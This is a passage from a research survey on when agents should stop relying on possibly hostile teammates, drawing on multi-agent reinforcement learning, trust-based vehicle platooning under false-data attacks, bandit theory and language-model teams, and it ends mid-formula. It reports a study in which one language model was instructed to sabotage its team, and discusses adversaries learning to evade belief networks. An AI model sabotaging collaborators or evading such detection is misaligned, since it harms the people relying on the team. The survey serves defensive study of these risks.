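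Li and colleagues prove that the ex interim policy weakly dominates the ex ante one as time goes to infinity, meaning it does at least as well whatever the true types are. The proof needs the limit because, as the table shows, the ex interim agent earns slightly less than the ex ante agent in the first ten rounds with a reliable teammate (8.9 against 9), since an early absence sometimes makes it work alone.

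### The matrix game, foraging and StarCraft tests

Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO in three environments. In the matrix game, two agents choose actions simultaneously 100 times. In one state they score by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones. Allies can agree on a convention and score every time, but an adversary that can predict the agent's choice can always stop it scoring. An agent that chooses at random still scores half the time, so 50 is the most it can expect under attack. The agent therefore has to be predictable to an ally but not to an adversary. Li and colleagues point out that the best robust policy may have to randomise like this, whereas ordinary cooperative teams always have an optimal policy that does not.

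The second environment was level-based foraging, with four players on a 12 × 12 grid. Li and colleagues turned off collisions so that an adversary could not block its teammates. The third was a battle in the video game StarCraft II, with four soldiers against three. One of the four could be the adversary, though the game does not let it shoot its own side.

They compared EIR-MAPPO with six other agents:

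- MAPPO and MADDPG, which learn to cooperate without considering adversaries.
- M3DDPG, described above.
- RMAAC, a method designed to withstand errors in what agents observe.
- EAR-MAPPO, an ex ante version of their own method without the belief network.
- An ideal agent that knew every teammate's true type.

In the hardest test, Li and colleagues froze each trained team and trained a new adversary against it, once for each position in the team. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three environments and did as well as the ideal agent. Without an attack, it cooperated as well as MAPPO.

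Matching the ideal agent is good evidence that the belief network works, because the new adversary trained against the complete system and could have learned to hide from the network if hiding had helped it. But the "worst case" here means the worst that one learning algorithm found.

The StarCraft and foraging tasks were also forgiving, because the team could still earn the maximum reward with one player working against it. In StarCraft, the remaining three soldiers faced three enemies, which is itself a standard task. A team that can succeed without any one member loses little by ignoring a suspect. An agent that ignores its teammate in Joint-or-solo loses more, earning 4 instead of 9.

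The recorded battles show why the belief matters. Good play needs focused fire (shooting one enemy at a time) and kiting (stepping out of range so the enemy has to chase). An adversary that walked away from the fight drew two MADDPG teammates after it, leaving the third to face three enemies. EAR-MAPPO sometimes learned to kite, but in one battle the adversary moved forward and two soldiers at half health retreated as if an ally were coming to cover them, which exposed a weaker teammate. EIR-MAPPO still focused its fire and kited when under attack.

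Li and colleagues then tested three other kinds of attack: a teammate that acts at random, noise in what one agent observes, and adversaries trained against a different team. Averaged over all the kinds of attack, EIR-MAPPO's reward was 5.81% higher than the baselines' in the matrix game, 5.88% higher in foraging and 25.45% higher in StarCraft. It coped with noisy observations despite never training with them, which Li and colleagues explain by saying that noise does harm only by changing what an agent does. RMAAC, which was trained for noise, failed against hostile actions. In the matrix game, some baselines occasionally scored higher, because a fixed strategy can happen to suit a particular attack.

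### One attacker, fixed from the start

Li and colleagues assume at most one adversary per game. With four agents, there are then five possibilities, since either none of them is an adversary or one of the four is. If any number could be hostile, there would be 16. With ten agents, the same change would raise the number from 11 to 1,024. Several adversaries could also support each other's deceptions. Li and colleagues call multiple attackers, occasional attacks and a wider range of types straightforward extensions, but their experiments include none of them.

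A teammate's type also stays fixed for the whole game. An adversary in training can behave well for a while and then attack, so the network can learn to account for that. But its training never includes games in which an attacker takes over an honest teammate halfway through. That teammate's early good behaviour was genuine, and it may delay the network's change of belief, much as a good record does under Bayes' rule.

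The guarantee is weakest where deadlines matter. In the StarCraft experiments, each step's reward counts for 5% less than the one before, so a reward 50 steps away counts for 8% as much as an immediate one. An advantage that is certain only in the limit may come too late to matter much. The guarantee also depends on the belief settling on the truth, which can happen only if the hostile teammate does something an honest one would not.

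Because half the training games contained an adversary, the network also learns to output probabilities that are right for that mix but can be wrong for others. In joint-or-solo, a network trained with equal numbers of reliable and hostile teammates would output a probability of 0.11 that a teammate is reliable after one absence, and the agent would work alone. If only one real teammate in a hundred is hostile, the correct probability is 0.93, and the agent should continue the joint task. A designer who knows the true rate could correct this by multiplying the network's odds on "reliable" by 99 before passing them to the policy, but Li and colleagues kept one mix throughout training and did not test such a correction.

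### Weighting the library by belief

Some methods keep a policy library but do not choose one member of it. The agent blends the stored policies instead, giving each a weight equal to its current belief in the matching type:

π(a | h) = Σ over k of [ p(k | h) × π_k(a | h) ]

where π_k is the stored policy for possibility k, and p(k | h) is the agent's belief in that possibility after the history h. If the agent's belief in a reliable teammate falls from 0.9 to 0.8, its behaviour shifts by the same amount and never jumps.

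*Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula in an algorithm called ATPO. The agent sees only part of its surroundings and can't see its teammates' actions or any rewards. For each possible combination of task and teammate, it has a model that predicts what it should observe. It updates its belief about which combination it faces by comparing these predictions with what it observes.

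Ribeiro and colleagues tested ATPO in 11 environments with 32 games in each. On average, the correct model became the most likely after about 5 steps, and its probability reached about 70% after 10 steps and about 90% after 20. Most games lasted 50 to 85 steps. On a scale where random actions score 0% and an agent with full knowledge scores 100%, ATPO scored between 84% and 99.7%.

The most relevant test of blending compared ATPO with an agent that picked a policy from the same library at random at every step, which is equivalent to blending the policies with fixed, equal weights. In a simple navigation task, ATPO earned 87 points and the random agent earned 40. In the cooking game Overcooked, ATPO earned 25 and the random agent 28, but scores varied too much between games to say which was better. Weighting policies by belief therefore helps a great deal in some tasks, but only if the belief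 settles quickly.

*RecBayes* uses the same blend for environments too large for such models. A recurrent network learns to recognise teams and tasks from recorded games and supplies the weights. On a scale where random play scores zero, the agent performed within 10% of the original teammates in 10 of 12 settings with one training method and 11 with another. Random play was very slow, so a fairly slow agent can still score well on this scale. In one of the weaker settings, a hunt on a 10 × 10 grid, the agent needed 79 steps on average with one method and 59 with the other, while agents that knew the task in advance needed 16 to 18.

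### When half-commitment is worse than either choice

Blending goes wrong in tasks that take several steps. Suppose the joint task and the solo task each take three steps in a row, and an agent that switches tasks partway through finishes neither and earns nothing. With a belief of 0.5, the agent should commit to the joint task, which is worth 5.5, rather than the solo task, which is worth 4.

An agent that blends the two policies in effect tosses a coin at every step. It picks the joint task three times running with a probability of 1/8, and the solo task three times running with the same probability. On average it earns

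(1/8 × 5.5) + (1/8 × 4) ≈ 1.2

which is less than a third of what it would get from the worse of the two commitments. At a belief of 0.9 the damage is smaller, since the agent earns 6.1 instead of 8.3. So blending does the most harm when the agent is most in doubt, which is when its designer wanted it to be careful.

This may explain an odd result for *RecBayes*. All three of its weaker scores came in tests where the agent had to identify the task, even though the network recognised tasks more easily than teams. The tasks differed in the side from which each member had to approach the target. An agent unsure whether to approach from the north or the south can waste many steps, while a little uncertainty about a teammate's habits matters less.

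A simple remedy is for the agent to draw one policy at random, in proportion to its belief, and follow it until the task is finished, much as PLASTIC-Model keeps one teammate model throughout each simulation. However, the agent can then no longer react as soon as its belief changes, which brings back some of the delay that blending was meant to remove.

A trained policy such as EIR-MAPPO avoids the problem differently. It takes the belief as an input but does not have to act in proportion to it. Because dithering gets no reward during training, the policy can learn to commit when the belief is 0.5 and still choose a guarded option where one exists.

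### Taking the best action from any stored policy

Another way to use the whole library is Generalized Policy Improvement. For each stored policy, the agent has an estimate Q of the total reward it would get by taking a given action now and following that policy afterwards. At every step, it takes the action with the highest estimate from any policy:

a = argmax over actions of [ max over i of Q_i(s, a) ]

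An agent using this rule can follow one policy for part of a task and another for the rest. If only the rewards have changed since the agent learned its policies, the rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as any of them. With a new teammate, the rewards stay the same but the consequences of the agent's actions change, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, try to reduce the error with difference rewards. The difference reward for an action is the team's reward minus the average reward the team would have received if the agent had chosen its action at random and its teammates' actions had stayed the same. An object that the teammate picks up therefore adds nothing to the agent's score. The estimates then depend less on what the old teammates did and more on what the agent contributed.

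In the main foraging tests, an agent and one teammate collected red, orange and yellow objects. The agent had trained with two teammates who each left something for it to collect, and then met a third who collected only yellow. In the second experiment, one stored policy had learned to collect red and the other orange, so the agent needed both. Without difference rewards, it often kept following the red policy after the red objects had run out, because its estimates were based on the teammate picking up everything else. This version earned 82% of what an agent trained with the new teammate earned, compared with 94.5% with difference rewards.

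Nigam and colleagues compared their method with three others. The first was a single policy trained with both known teammates, the simplest version of the fourth view. The second followed the best single policy in the library, chosen without error. The third blended the stored policies with equal weights, ignoring evidence about the teammate. Scores are percentages of what an agent trained with the new teammate earned.

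| Test | Policy improvement with difference rewards | One policy trained with all known teammates | Best single stored policy | Equal blend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging, half the stored skills useful | 95.9 | 74.2 | 79.6 | 57.5 |
| Foraging, all stored skills useful | 94.5 | 81.5 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| Foraging, no stored skill useful | 69.7 | 81.2 | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| Predators and prey | 86.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 61.6 |
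| Overcooked | 35.9 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The equal blend came last in four of the five tests. In a typical game of Overcooked, the team using it scored zero, even though putting one onion in the pot was worth 3 points. This fits the problem of half-commitment, because making soup means putting an onion and a tomato in the pot, starting the stove, waiting, and then plating and delivering the soup.

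The third row shows a risk in relying on this method for a fallback. When the library lacked the skill the agent needed, picking the best-looking action from any policy did worse than everything else. A library built only from games with cooperative teammates may not include the skill of working alone.

Even with a stand-alone policy in the library, the rule would not make the agent fall back in the joint-or-solo game. Suppose the library has one policy for a reliable teammate, with a value of 9 for the joint task, and one for a hostile teammate, with a value of 4 for the solo task. The rule picks the highest value, so the agent chooses the joint task in every round, whatever the teammate is like.

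Difference rewards don't change this. Compared with choosing a task at random, the joint task gains 3 points when the teammate turns up and loses 2 when it does not, for an average gain of 2.5 with a reliable teammate. The solo task gains 2 when the teammate stays away and loses 3 when it comes, for an average gain of 1 with a hostile one. The joint task still has the higher average. The rule uses the current situation but keeps no belief about the teammate, so repeated absences never count against the teammate. The rule can combine skills among unfamiliar but cooperative teammates, but an agent would need some other source of doubt before using it with a suspect one.

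### How well single policies adapt to strangers

The experiments by Nigam and colleagues put the plain single policy at a disadvantage because it trained with only two teammates. In Overcooked, it had learned to put either onions or tomatoes in the pot, but it did neither often enough with the new teammate. Researchers who rely on a single policy usually train it with many more teammates.

*JaxAHT*, the 2026 software library, includes a large benchmark of such methods. Its test teammates for level-based foraging, Overcooked and the card game Hanabi include hand-written programs and agents trained by several algorithms. Foraging and Overcooked also have agents modelled on recorded human play. The benchmark's methods include plain PPO and two extensions, LIAM and MeLIBA, which summarise the teammate's behaviour from the history of the game and give this summary to the policy. The summary serves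 roughly the same purpose with friendly teammates as the belief network in EIR-MAPPO does with hostile ones.

No algorithm was consistently the best, and modelling the teammate helped mainly in tasks where players take on different roles. This is encouraging for a policy that carries doubt, because a model of the teammate is useful when different teammates call for different actions, as reliable and hostile teammates usually do. It also suggests that a belief input may not help in every task.

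In in-context reinforcement learning, the agent's network stays fixed after training, and the agent adapts to a stranger only by reading the record of their interaction so far. Jing and colleagues' ICRL4AHT, another 2026 benchmark, tests such agents with unfamiliar teammates and kitchen layouts in a newer version of Overcooked. According to *JaxAHT*, the benchmark covers only that game and compares in-context learners only with each other, so it leaves open whether they adapt better than other kinds of agent.

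*JaxAHT* can make agents look more adaptable than they are. It divides the points an agent earned with each teammate by an estimate of the most any partner could earn with that teammate, because a low raw score might only mean that the teammate was weak. But these estimates are often too low. If an agent earns 150 points and the estimated best is 200, it scores 0.75, but if the true best is 250, it should score 0.6.

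The benchmark's teammates are all meant to be helpful, so it does not show how a single policy copes with a hostile one. If hostile teammates were added, the results would depend on how many there were, because the benchmark averages scores over all its teammates. In the joint-or-solo game, an agent that always picks the joint task scores 1 with the reliable teammate and 0.5 with the hostile one, while an agent that always works alone scores 0.44 and 1. With one teammate of each kind, their averages are nearly equal, at 0.75 and 0.72. With nine reliable teammates and one hostile one, they are 0.95 and 0.5.

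## How much team performance a fallback gives up

A team does worse with a hostile teammate than with a reliable one, but most of the difference is not the fault of the switch. In the joint-or-solo game, the agent averages 9 points a round with a reliable teammate and can average at most 4 with a hostile one. The missing 5 points are the harm of having a hostile teammate, and no rule for falling back can recover them. The switching rule is responsible for two other losses:

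- A false fallback costs 5 points a round, because the agent earns 4 alone when it would have averaged 9 on the joint task.
- Detection delay costs 2 points a round, because the agent averages 2 on the joint task when it could have earned 4 alone.

A false fallback therefore costs as much per round as a hostile teammate whom the agent recognised immediately.

### Both errors over 100 rounds

Suppose an agent uses Bayes' rule with a starting belief of 0.9 and never returns to the joint task once it has left. It falls back after about three rounds on average when paired with the hostile teammate. The delay lowers its score by about 6 points out of a possible 400.

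A reliable teammate misses the first two rounds 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The agent then works alone for the remaining 98 rounds and loses 490 points. The average loss across all reliable teammates is 4.9 points. A few absences in slightly later rounds can also trigger the switch, which raises the chance of a false fallback to about 1.7% and the average loss to about 8 points.

| Agent | Total with the reliable teammate | Total with the hostile teammate |
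| --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the joint task | 900 | 200 |
| Always works alone | 400 | 400 |
| Bayes' rule, permanent fallback | 892 | 394 |
| Return check with a margin of 0.5 | 900 | About 350 |
| Knows the teammate's type | 900 | 400 |

Performance under attack needs to be compared with the best possible performance under the same attack. The Bayesian agent's score fell from 892 to 394 with a hostile teammate, which would make it look fragile if reported alone, but the most it could have scored in that situation was 400.

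The best switching rule depends on how common hostile teammates are. If a share s of teammates is hostile, the average loss is

(1 − s) × F + s × D

where F is what the rule loses with a reliable teammate and D is what it loses with a hostile one. F is about 8 and D about 6 for the Bayesian agent, against almost 0 and about 50 for the return check. The return check is therefore better when less than roughly 15% of teammates are hostile.

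That range includes the 10% that the Bayesian agent's starting belief implies. The agent's threshold of 2/7 would be right if it could reverse its choice in the next round, but the switch is permanent and needs much stronger evidence.

### When working alone hides the evidence

A false fallback loses so many points here because the agent never returns to the joint task. If the agent could still see whether its teammate turned up while it worked alone, a single appearance after the two absences would raise its belief from 0.12 to 0.39, enough for it to return. The mistake would then usually last one round and lose 5 points instead of 490.

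If the agent can see whether its teammate attends the joint task only by going there itself, it has to go back occasionally to check. At a belief of 0.12, each check loses about 1 point on average, which is worthwhile even with only five rounds left.

Trials are less attractive when failure does damage. In the earlier example of two robots moving a beam, where letting go loses 30 points, one trial with the same belief and attendance rates would lose about 19 points on average. A designer can sometimes avoid this loss by letting the agent watch its teammate do something harmless.

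### Cars that stop trusting the radio

The same losses can be measured in physical units when cars follow one another closely. A car with adaptive cruise control keeps its distance using its own sensors. With cooperative adaptive cruise control, cars also send each other their position, speed and acceleration by radio. A car then learns that the one ahead is braking before its own sensors could detect it, so it can follow more closely. A line of cars driving this way is called a platoon.

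Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017), in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, examined three cooperative controllers and found that an attacker could defeat each of them by jamming the radio link or sending false data. They recommended combining misbehaviour detection with graceful degradation, which means giving up performance in steps instead of failing all at once.

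Garlichs, Willecke and colleagues (2019), in *TriP*, built a system of this kind. Each car compares the position and acceleration that its predecessor reports with what its own sensors measure, and checks the reported speed against the pace set by the platoon's leader. It also marks down jerky driving. It multiplies the results into a rating between 0 and 1, so one bad mismatch is enough to pull the rating down. A missing message counts as 0. The ratings feed into a trust score T, which determines how the car follows:

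- Above 0.8, it keeps the platoon's normal gap, g.
- Between 0.2 and 0.8, it widens the gap to g + (1.2v − g)(0.8 − T), where v is its speed in metres per second and 1.2 is the time gap in seconds for driving on sensors alone.
- Below 0.2, it switches to its own sensors and keeps dropping back.

Older ratings fade fastest when the trust score is high. With the published settings, one completely inconsistent message lowers a fully trusted car's score from about 0.93 to 0.25, and a second lowers it to 0.14, which triggers the switch to the fallback. If only one message was bad, three consistent ones bring the score back above 0.8. A good record therefore gives an attacker little protection, unlike under Bayes' rule. But two faulty messages from an honest car are also enough to end the cooperation.

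The different gaps translate into road capacity. The number of cars that can pass a point in one lane each hour is

flow = 3600v / (hv + L + d)

where v is the speed in metres per second, h is the time gap in seconds, L is the length of a car in metres, and d is any part of the gap that does not grow with speed, also in metres. The factor of 3600 converts seconds to hours. At 90 km/h, v is 25. The table assumes cars 5 metres long and uses a platoon gap of 5 metres, one of the settings that Garlichs and colleagues tested.

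| Mode | Gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full trust in the radio | 5 m | 0.2 | 9,000 |
| Reduced trust, T = 0.5 | 12.5 m | 0.5 | 5,143 |
| Reduced trust, T = 0.2 | 20 m | 0.8 | 3,600 |
| Sensors only | 30 m | 1.2 | 2,571 |

These figures are upper limits, because they describe one endless line of cars and real platoons leave space between one another. If every car falls back to its sensors, the lane carries 71% fewer cars, whether or not the messages were false. At 150 km/h, the loss rises to 82%, because the sensor-only gap grows with speed and the platoon gap does not.

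The loss is much smaller if only one car falls back. A platoon of eight cars with 5-metre gaps takes up 80 metres of road. With one gap of 30 metres, it takes up 105 metres, which reduces the flow by 24%. Something close to this happened in one of the simulations by Garlichs and colleagues, where the attacked car dropped back and the three cars behind it eventually returned to 5-metre gaps.

A fallback policy can deliberately split the platoon, so that a car stops relying on the teammate it distrusts but keeps cooperating with the others. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, a demonstration from the SecForCARs research project, a car first widens its gap as an attack becomes more likely. Past a second threshold, it leaves the platoon and leads a new one made up of the cars behind it.

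Radio messages can also go missing without any attack. *Impact of Communication Loss on MPC based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) simulates 5 to 25 vehicles that lose up to 60% of their messages at random. A larger time gap between vehicles improved string stability (the shrinking of a disturbance as it passes down the line) but reduced the number of cars the road could carry. A designer who widens gaps to allow for an unreliable radio gives up some road capacity on every journey.

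Vehicles can sometimes fall back to sensors without lengthening the gap between them. In *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection*, Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti (2024) designed a sensor-only controller that aims for the same short gap as the radio one, for example 6 metres at 90 km/h. They tested both modes, without an attack, on four small car-like robots that aimed to stay 0.5 metres apart while the leader repeatedly sped up and slowed down. The table gives the results for the gap between the leader and the robot behind it.

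| Gap behind the leader | Radio and sensors | Sensors only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.46 m | 0.45 m |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 m | 0.09 m |
| Smallest | 0.30 m | 0.25 m |

In this design, a false fallback makes the ride less steady but does not take up more road. The result depends on generous assumptions, though. Lyons and colleagues assume that each vehicle knows the platoon's target speed and has reliable sensors, that all vehicles can brake equally hard, and that a vehicle can change its acceleration instantly. They acknowledge that real vehicles can't change their acceleration instantly.

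### Switching while the gap is still short

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed v and can brake equally hard. If the front car makes an emergency stop and the follower begins braking τ seconds later, the follower travels vτ metres further before stopping, so it avoids a collision only if the gap was at least that long. At 90 km/h, a gap of 5 metres allows a delay of 0.2 seconds, and a gap of 30 metres allows 1.2 seconds.

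A car with a trustworthy radio can follow 0.2 seconds behind the car in front because that car signals when it brakes. Once the follower stops trusting the radio, it loses this warning but is still only 5 metres behind. Widening the gap to 30 metres takes ten seconds if the follower slows down at 1 metre per second squared and then speeds up again at the same rate. For the first few of those seconds, it has neither the early warning nor enough distance to make up for losing it.

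The gradual stage in *TriP* reduces this danger only when trust falls slowly. Even then, the formula takes the car only 60% of the way to its sensor-only gap before it switches. In the table, that is a gap of 20 metres instead of 30. When two bad messages in a row take the trust score from 0.93 to 0.14, the car has no time to drop back.

Braking harder opens the gap faster, but it disturbs the cars behind. Garlichs and colleagues simulated a platoon travelling at 150 km/h with gaps of 5 metres, in which an attacker falsely announced an extreme emergency stop. The car behind the attacker braked as hard as the simulator allowed, then recognised the mismatch, lowered its trust in the attacker and dropped back. No cars crashed, but the next three also briefly lost trust in the cars ahead of them, because a sudden defensive manoeuvre at first looks much like an attack. A fallback can set off false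 fallbacks further back in the platoon. A *TriP* car warns its followers with an extra message when it switches to its sensors, but this helps only if they still trust it.

Lyons and colleagues point out that earlier designs relied on detecting the attack quickly, and that it is hard to guarantee safety after the sensors take over because brakes have a limited force. Their solution is to make sure that the sensor controller could always prevent a collision if it had to take over, as the Simplex architecture does for a complex controller. The car's acceleration is the sum of a sensor term and a radio term, with two restrictions on the radio term:

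- The controller caps the radio term, so that false messages alone can shrink the gap by at most a chosen fraction, α, of its target length. With a target of 6 metres and α at 0.5, at least 3 metres should remain.
- If the car gets too close for the speed at which it is approaching the one ahead, the controller ignores the radio term completely and brakes as hard as it can.

This moves some of the performance loss from the fallback to normal driving. A smaller α leaves more room for error but limits how much the radio can help, even when every message is honest. The guarded joint task in the previous section has the same tradeoff.

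Lyons and colleagues then simulated 11 vehicles with the attack detector turned off and fed false acceleration data to all of them. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of three patterns of false data, each ending with an emergency stop by the leader. Their controller had no collisions. A controller that plans ahead did better when planning one second ahead than two, but it still avoided collisions during the emergency stop in only 28% to 54% of runs. A controller designed to withstand false data always had collisions during the stop, though they note that the stop falls outside that method's assumptions.

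An undetected attack could no longer cause a crash in their design, so slow detection did much less harm. An attacker could still make the gap vary, which wastes fuel, so the robots also had a detector. It compared the predicted and measured speed of the robot ahead, and switched to sensors only if the difference stayed above a threshold for half a second. The wait was meant to reduce false alarms, but it would be dangerous in a system that depended on fast detection, since a car at 90 km/h travels 12.5 metres in half a second.

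The design also shows that a fallback can cut off the evidence needed to end it. After detecting an attack, the platoon moves the vehicle sending false messages to the back so that the others can use their radios again. With no vehicle behind it to check its messages against its movements, the platoon cannot tell whether the attack has stopped.

### What theory says about the cost of switching

Rearranging or rejoining a platoon takes time and fuel. In many tasks, changing policy itself causes a loss, in addition to the rewards lost before and after the change. Researchers have studied this with bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between several actions and sees only the loss from the one it chose. They measure regret, which is the agent's total loss minus the total loss from always taking the best single action in hindsight.

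*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) studies a setting where each round's loss is between 0 and 1 and each change of action adds 1 to the total loss. Without the switching cost, the best possible algorithm has a worst-case regret that grows like T^(1/2), where T is the number of rounds. The paper proves that with the switching cost, this regret has to grow like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, that is about 10,000 instead of 1,000, also ignoring constant factors. The average regret per round still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly.

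The proof uses a case that could arise with a doubtful teammate. The losses of all the actions rise and fall together at random, but one action is always better than the others by a small amount, ε. When the agent's loss goes up, it can't tell whether it chose badly or everything got worse. It can find the best action only by switching between actions and comparing their losses, which takes roughly 1/ε² switches. If it switches less often, it may lose ε in each round, or εT in total. When ε is T^(−1/3), the loss from switching and the loss from not switching enough are both about T^(2/3), so the agent can't avoid one of them.

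If each switch costs c instead of 1, the regret grows like c^(1/3), so a switch that costs eight times as much only doubles the regret. Dekel and colleagues also show that if an algorithm achieves T^(1/2) regret when there are no switching costs, an adversary can force it to switch in almost every round, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) works out the logarithmic factor, showing that with a fixed number of actions, the lowest possible worst-case regret grows like (T / log T)^(2/3). The usual approach, keeping one action for a whole block of rounds, does slightly worse. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times within a block and gives the most weight to what it observes just before and just after a switch. The practical lesson for an agent that can tolerate a policy change is to compare its rewards on either side of the change, when the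 task has had little time to become easier or harder.

These bounds also help explain why it matters whether the agent can see its teammate while working alone. If the agent sees the losses of every action, including those it didn't choose, regret grows only as T^(1/2), even with switching costs. This is the case in the joint-or-solo game when attendance is always visible, because the agent can work out what reward each task would have given.

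The theory is much less useful when the teammate reacts to the agent. Dekel et al. and Gan both assume that an adversary fixes all the losses before the game begins. The hostile teammate in the joint-or-solo game fits this assumption if its attendance doesn't depend on what the agent does, but not if it decides whether to come after seeing the agent's earlier choices.

Suppose a teammate comes only if the agent picked the joint task in the previous round. An agent that works alone for 100 rounds earns 400 points, and the teammate never comes. With the teammate absent, the joint task would have earned nothing in any of those rounds, so the agent's regret is zero. But if the agent had always picked the joint task, the teammate would have come in every round after the first, and the agent would have earned 990. Regret leaves out the lost 590 points because it is calculated as if the teammate's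 behavior did not depend on the agent's choices.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) made this objection in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* and proposed policy regret, which compares the agent's performance with what it would have been if the agent had followed the alternative from the start. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also says that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. In the example, the policy regret is 590.

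Guarantees on policy regret depend on how much the teammate remembers. If it reacts only to a limited number of recent rounds, an agent can keep its policy regret growing slower than the number of rounds, T. Dekel and colleagues show that T^(2/3) is also the best possible rate in this case. Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee slower-than-T growth if the teammate's memory is unlimited.

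Suppose an agent has one of two possible teammates and doesn't know which. One turns up for the rest of the game only if the agent picked the joint task in the first round, and the other only if the agent worked alone in that round. Whichever the agent chooses, it may have the teammate that will now never turn up, and it would then get 6 points less in every later round than if it had made the other choice. A partner who punishes a single withdrawal forever also reacts permanently to a single choice, and a saboteur might too.

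### Which experiments report both sides

To calculate the average loss from a switching rule, a designer needs to know how it performs with reliable teammates and with hostile ones. Few of the experiments report both. Lyons and colleagues do, and so do Li and colleagues, who found that with no adversary present, their policy cooperated as well as one produced by ordinary cooperative training.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's results in the game of Coins can be broken down in the same way as the joint-or-solo game. The best result for two cooperators was 68 points each, and the best an agent could do against a defector was 2. The switching agent earned 63 with a copy of itself, so it lost 5 points by using the switching rule with a cooperative partner. Against a defector it earned −14, which is 82 points less than two cooperators earned. Of those 82 points, 66 were lost because the partner was a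 defector and only 16 because of the switching rule.

Other studies cover only one side. Barrett and colleagues' experiments and the *JaxAHT* benchmark use teammates who are meant to help, so they can't show how long an agent would keep relying on a hostile one. Garlichs and colleagues report that *TriP* prevented every crash that the attacks had caused without it, but not how often an honest car would lose its follower's trust during normal driving.

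Detectors may switch cars to a fallback when there is no attack. Garlichs and colleagues note that an earlier detector by DeBruhl and colleagues, which also switched cars to their sensors, was sensitive to noise when the platoon accelerated legitimately. In *PRIME*, Kalogiannis, Hartmann and Papadimitratos likewise warn that a detector can mistake harmless variations in driving for an attack.

If attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can account for most of the performance lost to fallbacks. Suppose that one journey in 10,000 involves an attacker, and that a detector catches every attack but also triggers on one honest journey in 100. In 10,000 journeys, the cars will fall back once because of an attack and about 100 times because of false alarms. A study that puts an attacker in every run can't measure how often fallbacks happen on honest journeys, however many runs it includes.

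## When the team members are language models

A team can also consist of language models, programs that read text and write a reply. The members exchange messages and then agree on an answer or divide the work. As a fallback, a member that stops relying on a teammate can ignore that teammate's messages and continue with the others, keep the answer it had before the discussion, or do the whole task alone.

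A language model can switch to a fallback policy easily, because it does not have to widen a gap or leave a platoon as a vehicle does. But a false message stays in the text the model works from, and can still affect its answer, even after the model has decided to ignore the sender. Falling back on an answer it wrote before the discussion is safer than writing a new one, because the distrusted teammate had no influence on the earlier answer.

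### What a capable model loses by working alone

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four models. Each model first answered alone. The team then discussed the question openly for four rounds, without assigned roles, and chose its answer by majority vote. In one set of tests, teams of different models, such as GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

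| Benchmark | Team | Best member alone | Average member alone | At least one member right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU Pro (many academic subjects) | 86.0 | 86.5 | 77.3 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 76.0 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51.0 | 52.0 | 38.3 | 62.3 |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 28.0 | 29.0 | 17.6 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63.0 | 73.5 | 51.0 | 79.0 |

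Pappu and colleagues emphasise how far the teams fell short of the scores in the last column, which a team would get if it always followed a member who was right. The shortfall ranges from 6.3% of that score on MMLU Pro to 41.1% on HLE. A fallback can't recover it, because an agent working alone doesn't know which member is right on each question.

The comparison with the best member matters more for a fallback. On four of the benchmarks, the best member scored 0.5 to 2 points higher alone than its team did, a difference of a question or two. On MATH-500, it scored 10.5 points higher. It would therefore have lost nothing by leaving the team.

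Team members other than the strongest would have lost accuracy by falling back to their own answers. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52% alone, but the next best member, GPT-4o, scored 35% and would have lost 16 points by leaving the team. Across the five benchmarks, a member picked at random from a team with only honest teammates would have lost about 9 to 13 points by falling back. An agent therefore has to judge its own ability as well as its teammate's reliability before it falls back.

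In a second set of tests, teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. One member received an expert's reasoning about each item. A ranking's error was the total number of places by which its items were out of position. The informed member's own ranking had an error of about 15 and the team's about 25, even though the experimenters had identified that member as the expert and told the others to adopt its ranking unless they had a specific reason to change it. When all four members received the expert information, the team's error was about 16, so discussion alone did little harm.

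The uninformed members caused most of the loss by proposing rank positions halfway between their own and the expert's. Teams that compromised more did worse, and teams fell further behind their expert as Pappu and colleagues increased team size from two to eight. An expert in such a team would do better to keep its own ranking, even with no reason to distrust the others.

### One member instructed to sabotage the team

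Pappu and colleagues also gave one member the worst possible ranking and instructed it to make the team do badly. Nobody else had special information. The team's rankings got only slightly worse, in both the Moon task and a similar one about a yacht fire at sea. Pappu and colleagues suggest that compromise dilutes a saboteur's input for the same reason it dilutes an expert's. If four members had equal influence, each would determine a quarter of the result.

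If they are right, such a team has a defence that needs no switch and has no detection delay. But the drawbacks of this defence are always present, including when every member is honest and one of them knows the answer.

The evidence is thin. Pappu and colleagues ran each condition three times, using GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024. They did not test whether compromise caused the result, and the final vote could explain much of it, because a lone saboteur in a team of four has one vote against three. The saboteur also had nothing the others needed, so they could ignore it without losing anything.

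### When the teammate holds information the agent needs

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on a task where each member has only part of the information. Two agents have to find a way through a maze on a 6 × 6 grid. Each sees a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents can discuss it in any way they like for up to 50 turns, but they can move only when both agree. The score is

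(a − b) / a

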